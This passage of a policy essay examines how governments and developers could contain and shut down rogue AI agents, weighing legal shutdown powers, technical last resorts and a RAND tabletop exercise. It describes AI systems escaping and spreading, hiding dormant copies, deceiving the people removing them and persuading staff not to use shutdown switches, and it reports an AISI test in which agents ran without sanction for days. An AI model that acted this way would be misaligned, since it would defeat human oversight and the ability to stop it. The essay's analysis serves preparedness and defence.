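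This protects the public against a panicky official, but each step that fails shows the system what people can do and gives it time to prepare for the next one. Gruetzemacher also asks for very high confidence before anyone takes Class 2 measures, but concedes in a footnote that nobody is likely to have it quickly. Automatic triggers don't solve this problem for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. A false alarm that shut down a national power grid once a century, at a cost of $1 trillion, would cost an average of $10 billion a year.

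Responders may not know at first whether a case is accidental or adversarial, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not explain how to tell. A reasonable default would be to trip the breaker in either case and prevent it from resetting until someone has checked whether the system changed its behaviour in response.

### Removing the threat and restoring service

Containing an agent may not eliminate it, so responders also have to remove whatever would let it start again. Gruetzemacher calls this threat neutralisation. In an accidental case, it may only mean turning off the feature that let several agents trigger one another. An adversarial system may have left a dormant copy, ready to restart when people become less vigilant. It may also still be running in confinement, where it can try to deceive the people trying to remove it.

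The tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 show the difference on a small scale. Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had already lasted three days, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. By then one agent had left accounts and other material on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents had found and used them. Ending the runs did not remove this material, so AISI had to work with GitHub to take it down. OpenAI likewise overlooked one version of its research models that month.

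Containment keeps doing damage until the agent is removed, so the pressure to restore service grows every day. But if responders reconnect everything while one copy survives, the shutdown may have been for nothing. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected networks and computers altogether. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

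Recovery can begin before removal is complete, though it will be slower and more painful. Success also depends on more than speed. A government that restored power within a week by giving one company permanent control of the grid would have fewer options in the next emergency.

### How delay changes the task

Suppose an agent starts as a single copy and the number of copies doubles every 6 hours. After *t* hours there are 2^(*t*/6) copies. There would be 16 copies to contain if the response began after 24 hours, and 256, or 16 times as many, if it began after 48 hours.

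Whether responders can catch up depends on how fast they remove copies. The results below are for responders who remove 10 copies an hour while the rest keep spreading.

| Response begins after | Copies | New copies an hour | Time to remove them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16 | About 2 | About 2 hours |
| 36 hours | 64 | About 7 | About 12 hours |
| 48 hours | 256 | About 30 | Never, at this rate |

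The agent reaches the turning point, about 87 copies, after 39 hours. Wasil and colleagues would give the government 48 hours to halt a dangerous system and secure its weights, which is too long in this example.

Freezing all copying at once would help, but one missed copy is enough to restart the spread. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have an 85% chance of finding all 16 (0.99¹⁶) but only an 8% chance of finding all 256. A single missed copy would multiply back to 256 in two days.

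These figures are invented, and no agent could keep growing this fast for long. After a week there would be 268 million copies, and each copy of a capable model needs expensive hardware. But the example shows why Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It also shows why slowing the spread helps, since responders would face only 16 copies after two days if the number doubled every 12 hours instead of every 6. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks at the services a rogue system might use to spread, such as cloud providers, banks and websites that offer online work.

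### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The paper examines three options with global reach and leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

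The first is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce this to about 50 volts, and many data centres are probably well shielded. Nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. One explosion strongly affects about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. The pulse could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever survived. Vermeer doubts that it is viable.

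The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks could happen in three ways:

- The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop announcing their routes. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address book could turn it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries, which makes this more practical. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses and avoid the address book entirely.
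- Workers could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, some of them still planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

Any of these measures would do great economic harm and disrupt public safety, finance and industry. They would also only contain the system, so people would still have to organise its removal, without the internet.

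The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would track down copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools less destructive than the other two options and more likely to work, but nobody has built them. People would need a way to remove digital vermin afterwards, and the rogue system might exploit it. A hunter strong enough to win might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too, although it would have the advantage of being able to use whole data centres openly. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly to remove the rogue system after other measures had contained it, because the tools cannot quickly cut off what the system depends on.

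Vermeer suggests combining the options, with the pulse as a last resort, but concludes that even the combination might fail. The paper's most useful finding is that the task is difficult partly because the paper assumes one country acts alone without preparation. If governments agreed on procedures beforehand, each could take smaller and more precise measures at home. The poor prospects of all three options are also a strong reason to prevent such a crisis.

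### Finding the machines and persuading their owners

Every measure short of a general shutdown requires someone to know where the agent is running. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down an AI system is relatively simple if it is only in data centres, but if it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible. They see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or tracking shipments of new chips, but there is no working prototype of a chip that securely reports its own location. Governments could therefore start a register of large data centres now, while it is easier to compile than it will be later, though it wouldn't help them find copies on personal computers.

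The owner of the hardware then has to act. Vermeer told USA Today that turning off a data centre stops everything its customers are doing, so the company risks lawsuits and angry customers. If the company isn't liable for leaving the agent running, using the switch may never be rational for it. As with a developer's decision to pause, the company would bear the cost while most of the benefit went to others.

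The law could change this by making operators liable for unreasonable delay and protecting those who shut an agent down in good faith. Neither rule would help if an owner wants the agent to keep running or doesn't know it is there. Governments would need the power to order a shutdown in the first case, and technical help from internet providers in the second.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that the developer may also be unable to control systems running on outside hardware.

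Some agents built on such a model can still be contained. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and most people who run them use them for ordinary work. If one company's purchasing agent misbehaves because of a careless instruction, that company can stop it without anyone having to find the other copies.

The problem is much harder if the unwanted goal comes from the model's training, because every copy may share it. The developer could publish a corrected version and warn users, and cloud providers could refuse to run the old one. But some people would never hear the warning, and others would ignore it. Hardware requirements make containment easier for now, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, most of which are in data centres. As smaller models improve, more of the capable ones will run on a laptop.

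Barnett and colleagues list several ways to prevent this situation. Models that run only on particular hardware would be easier to recall. Governments could also monitor or restrict personal computers, though this would be extremely intrusive. Neither technology is ready. Limiting the release of high-risk models requires no new technology, but it means giving up some of the benefits of open release, including the independence from large developers that helped Hugging Face to investigate its break-in. As a compromise, the developer could offer a new model only through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights if nothing alarming happened. Some dangers would take longer to appear, but the developer could at least correct the ones it found while it still controlled every copy.

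### Making a shutdown bearable

Shutting down an agent is only worthwhile if it does less harm than leaving the agent running. That condition becomes harder to meet as companies come to rely on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Small companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

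Keeping a second model ready is a natural precaution, but if the scaffolding switches to it automatically, a faulty agent will keep running after the first model's developer has cut it off. An automatic switch is harmless after a technical failure, but companies should require a person to approve the switch after a safety stop.

Gruetzemacher's first priorities for a country are food, medicines and spare power capacity. Billions of people could lose food, water or medical care in a Class 2 shutdown, and losing natural gas in winter would be particularly dangerous in cold places. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their work. Such preparations also make a shutdown more likely when it is needed, because an official who expects hospitals to run out of power in two days will hesitate much longer than one who knows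 they can last a month.

Gruetzemacher would also make some systems easier to stop. Robots could require regular authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software could not override it. Power stations could keep a physical switch that nobody can bypass over a network, and require two people to be present for a restart. These measures are meant to let people regain control, though with heavy losses, in cases where they otherwise never could.

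Gruetzemacher adds that visible preparation could deter an AI system from trying to take control, since it would be less sure of winning. This could work only on a system that weighs its chances, and it might fail even then, because a system that expects people to replace it soon has little to lose by trying. Stix and colleagues also argue that people would still need emergency plans if researchers solved alignment, since a well-intentioned system can malfunction. A physical switch still works during a malfunction, though deterrence does not.

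### Systems far more capable than people

Some critics think all this planning fails where it matters most, against systems far more capable than people. Such a system could anticipate the plan, hide until it was safe from shutdown, or persuade someone to leave it running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce such a system. Soares told The Spectator that countries should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort if diplomacy failed. This plan would also cut off what AI systems depend on, but before the dangerous system existed.

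Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outsmart such a system if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits. However intelligent it is, it can't run without power or, as far as anyone knows, break well-designed encryption by brute force. Another RAND paper, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, is similarly hopeful about safeguards for critical infrastructure. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to it, points out that defences that could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm would also protect people from a hostile state's system or an open-weight one, which aligning a single company's model would not do.

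These defences depend on people, which makes them vulnerable. A power station's switch may be impossible to hack, but an AI system could still persuade the engineer not to use it, or become so useful that nobody wants to. Encryption also protects only the systems that use it properly, and an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't. The critics are therefore probably right about a vastly more capable system that has already spread widely, and Gruetzemacher's own framework includes no response for that case.

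The objection is much weaker for today's agents, which people have repeatedly stopped, and for a stronger system in the first hours after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Only developers are likely to be able to act in that period, so they need a shutdown procedure that their night staff are authorised to use and have practised.

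## Government powers to order a shutdown

A developer may fail to use a good shutdown procedure because it disputes the danger, fears the cost or doesn't know that its agent is involved. To intervene, a government may need the legal power to demand information, order a company to stop a model, or shut down infrastructure such as data centres, networks and power supplies. Handing over logs takes some of a developer's staff time, while stopping a model affects everyone who uses it. Turning off a data centre affects customers who may have nothing to do with AI.

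One incident may require more than one power. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that a government agency first coordinate emergency containment, then use a separate authority to gather information about the cause. This order is sensible because a full investigation can take weeks, but officials need a few facts at the start to know which company to call.

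This was roughly the position in early December 2026:

| | Demand information | Order a company to stop a model | Shut down infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, the Commission | Yes, the Commission, for models on the EU market | Left to national governments |
| United States | General powers such as subpoenas | No dedicated federal power; a bill would create one | Older emergency laws, untested on AI |
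| United Kingdom | A pending bill would add a power | No dedicated power | General emergency law, untested on AI |
| China | Yes, regulators | Yes, regulators, for services offered to the public | Yes, with the cabinet's approval for network restrictions |

British and American officials are weakest in the powers that fall between voluntary requests and emergency orders. If a company refuses to stop a model, they may have to choose between asking again and using a law written for emergencies such as wars and floods.

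### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power over a single model. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine providers, so ignoring a request could be expensive.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a model's risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

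The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. National authorities can ask it to act, but even in an emergency they cannot use the Act to withdraw a dangerous model themselves.

The European Commission's *Article 91* covers requests for information, and the AI Office sent its first in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. If the answers are inadequate,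 the office can evaluate a model itself.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit helping to enforce the EU AI Act has only 36 staff. Keeping two of them on duty at all hours would take more than eight people, nearly a quarter of the unit.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. But a withdrawal only ends a model's availability in Europe, so agents running in Virginia could still attack a server in Frankfurt. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw.

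### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the federal government has relied mostly on information that companies agree to share.

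*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. It also finds that the White House's AI Action Plan does not specify which legal authorities agencies would use in an emergency. The report recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails. It also recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests models, the lead agency on AI risks.

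The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a national emergency close radio stations, but closing wire networks requires a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote these provisions long before the internet existed, and they are poorly suited to an AI agent that no state controls.

The main bill on the subject is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

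A company that defied an emergency order would pay a fine of up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, defiance would lose money for a company whose system earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a developer whose model earned $100 million a day would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, so the penalty should rise with revenue.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied to that incident. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

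The bill was still in committee on 26 November, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro.

California may move sooner. On 16 November the governor's administration published recommendations that would let state officials halt a model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test them regularly.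 The procedures would cover halting a training run, so the state could stop a model that nobody outside the company had used.

The recommendations are not law. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the legislature to pass them. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could complicate this. As introduced, it would stop states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether it would affect an emergency order.

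### The United Kingdom

Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a September 2025 finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's study, warned that ministers might try to act in a crisis and find that their measures had no effect. The centre wanted ministers to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct the companies' actions and restrict access to their models. TIME reported that the study made 34 proposals, including regular drills.

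The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that ban activities or take over property when something threatens serious damage to human welfare. They could probably use it to close a data centre. But they would have to write the regulations during the emergency, and most of the companies whose help they needed would be abroad.

The government's programme for 2026 did not include an AI bill (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). Members of Parliament therefore tried to add shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. In June, Sobel proposed an amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer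 system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment had Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent supporters.

Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, and *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes the peers' case for it. The government rejected it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that ministers argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This is true, but it is a weak reason for refusing the power, because closing a British data centre would still stop the copies running there, and no other government can order that.

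Instead, the UK government chose a power to gather information. Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) reported the minister's promise on 13 October. Six days later, the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will set out the details later. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the clause applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

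MPs were still debating the bill in late November. A UK Parliament amendment list shows that the bill also includes a power to give directions when national security is at risk. This power might apply to an AI developer if the government had designated it a critical supplier, but the drafters did not have runaway agents in mind.

### China

China's government has all three powers, spread over several laws. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. Regulators can also order the provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can restrict communications in part of the country during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Before that law existed, the government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet for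 about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

China also has a general emergency-management system, which sorts incidents into four levels of severity. County governments handle the least serious, and the central government takes over when a province cannot cope. A province could use its existing staff and command centres for an AI emergency. The national plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on its monitoring list, but that alone does not establish how serious an AI incident must be before a province should act, or which company it should call.

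The 2023 rules do not apply to research models that a company has not offered to the public. The EU's power, the American bill and Sobel's amendment have much the same gap, since each applies only to models on sale or in wide use. California's is the only proposal for new powers that clearly covers models still in a laboratory's own tests, where the July break-in began.

### A rehearsal in Washington

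RAND has tested how officials might use such powers. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with a different group, over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of a National Security Council committee that had to advise the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

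The four groups had 50 members. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was made up entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first half, the committee learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

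**Attribution.** Every group argued about who was responsible, because the answer changed what they wanted to do:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

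The responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation. Participants therefore wanted a much faster way to trace an attack and tell whether it was an accident. They also named three measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

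All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. Participants did not know which machines were most at risk, where those machines were or how to turn off some without turning off all of them. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they resorted to the government's general list of critical sectors. Any targeted shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, many of them foreign. Participants also could not estimate the economic damage.

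Participants wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said that the United States had neither thought this through nor built the capabilities. Their ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

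A role-play like this is good at revealing missing information. If experienced officials ask which systems they can switch off and nobody can answer, that is useful to know, however unlikely the scenario is. The exercise also showed that reasonable people would favour opposite policies depending on one unknown fact.

The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the designers chose the attack. It also can't show whether any response would work, since the participants only made recommendations and the second half was the same whatever they had advised. The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four received almost the same briefing. Many of the participants already had an interest in AI. A real committee would also have had its own staff and possibly secret plans.

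The exercise may have made attribution too easy, because after a week the organisers told participants who was responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI established that the agents were its own nine days after they entered Hugging Face, even though the two companies were in contact and the credentials matched. If the agents' operator had said nothing, attribution could have taken much longer.

### When an agent is in several countries

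If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer's government can stop it worldwide with one order to one company. The US government could stop many of the leading American models this way if it had the power to give such an order. A British hospital could then lose a model it relied on because of a decision in which Britain had no say. This is a further reason for British organisations to rely less on foreign technology, as Kelly discusses.

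National shutdown orders fail when copies of an agent no longer depend on its developer, as with open-weight or stolen models. Suppose an agent has 20 copies in each of five countries and the number doubles every six hours. Four countries shut theirs down immediately, but the fifth is still looking for a legal basis to act. Its 20 copies will grow to 100, the original total, in about 14 hours (6 × log₂5), and the four countries will have to start again. An agreement between countries to act at the same time may therefore help more than a stronger power in any one country.

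Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China about rogue agents in place before a crisis. This has partly happened. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control".

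The most specific result of the talks concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both sides keep the agreement, it does not cover an agent that escapes from a civilian company, which is what an incident channel is meant to handle.

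A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Contacts between technical staff may be more reliable. Chatham House, a British think tank, draws this lesson from the 2017 WannaCry attack, when malicious software spread around the world and experts shared information outside normal diplomacy. CNAS also recommends working with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

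Each side would have to believe the other. If American officials said that an agent attacking Chinese power stations had escaped from a company, Chinese officials might suspect a cover story. The Americans could support their claim by sharing logs or a way to recognise the agent, but sharing these could expose secrets or security flaws. The two governments could decide in advance what each would share, and rehearse the exchange with an invented incident. They could also agree to give notice before any large shutdown, because a country that suddenly disconnects its networks may appear to be preparing for war.

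### Objections and safeguards

Emergency powers are easy to abuse. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for about five days during mass protests. When American senators proposed wider presidential powers over networks in 2010, critics called the bill an internet kill switch, and the sponsors rewrote it to say that the president could not shut down the internet. People now use AI models to find information, write and organise. A government with the power to shut down a model could use it because the model embarrassed ministers, or to punish a developer that had fallen out of favour.

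*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who decides, what stops and when a shutdown is justified. These are reasons to write the law carefully before an emergency, since a government without such a law may claim much wider powers once one begins. Parliament also needs time to read the law. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) objects that British ministers introduced their information clause at the last substantive parliamentary stage, although it would give them broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world. She also cites research suggesting that regulation already reduces access to AI models, since companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

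Several proposals and existing laws contain safeguards:

| | Threshold | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment (proposed) | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | None in the text | Report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court can cancel some measures or award compensation |
| California's recommendations (proposed) | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Ends once the imminent danger has passed | Developers can go to court; officials investigate after each order |
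| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that other laws cannot deal with well enough | 30 days | Lapses after seven days unless Parliament approves |
| US law on emergencies in the power grid | The president declares an emergency | 15 days, renewable | The president must confirm each renewal |

California would also require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If cancelling one customer's access were enough, they could not stop the whole model. Neither new proposal sets an expiry date for an order, and both should. Ending an order "once the danger has passed" leaves the decision to the officials who gave it, who may not want to admit it was unnecessary.

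A time limit also helps with false alarms. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and developer $100 million a day, and that a real emergency would do $10 billion of damage if nobody acted. The order is worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency exceeds

break-even probability = daily cost × number of days ÷ damage prevented.

This is $300 million ÷ $10 billion, or 3%, for a three-day order, and 30% for a 30-day order. Officials could therefore act on fairly weak evidence, provided the order expired in three days and renewing it required much stronger evidence and a judge's approval. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that three days are long enough to find out whether the alarm is real.

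At 3%, though, 97 orders in 100 would turn out to be unnecessary. Few officials would keep their jobs with that record, even if every decision had been correct. Political pressure could also push officials toward ordering shutdowns. Frazier cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Compensating companies that did nothing wrong would make unnecessary orders easier to accept. The money should come from general taxation, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget might wait too long to order a shutdown.

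The same arithmetic is a reason not to use infrastructure powers early. If closing a group of data centres cost $5 billion a day, a three-day order would cost more than the emergency, however strong the evidence. TechRadar similarly objects that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. It prefers revoking that agent's access. Revoking access is the right response to most incidents, but it requires someone to identify the agent and its operator to cooperate.

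Shutdown switches could also become targets. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised security and civil-rights concerns about building switches into many networked products. An attacker who gained control of the switches could shut down hospitals or power stations, and a hostile AI system might use them to disable the computers defending against it.

The danger of an attacker taking over a shutdown switch depends on how many machines the switch controls. Suppose there are 100 data centres, each with its own switch, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any given switch. On average, one data centre a year is wrongly shut down, and its customers can move to another. With a single national switch and the same 1% chance, all 100 are shut down at once, about once a century. The average number of data centres shut down per year is the same, but customers have nowhere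 to move. It is safer to give each site its own switch, which staff operate by hand after receiving an order.

Data centre staff must be able to verify that a shutdown order is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a data centre with a convincing forged email from a minister, without touching its computers. Sobel's amendment would deal with this by requiring secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises. Some exercises should include a forged order to check that staff refuse it.
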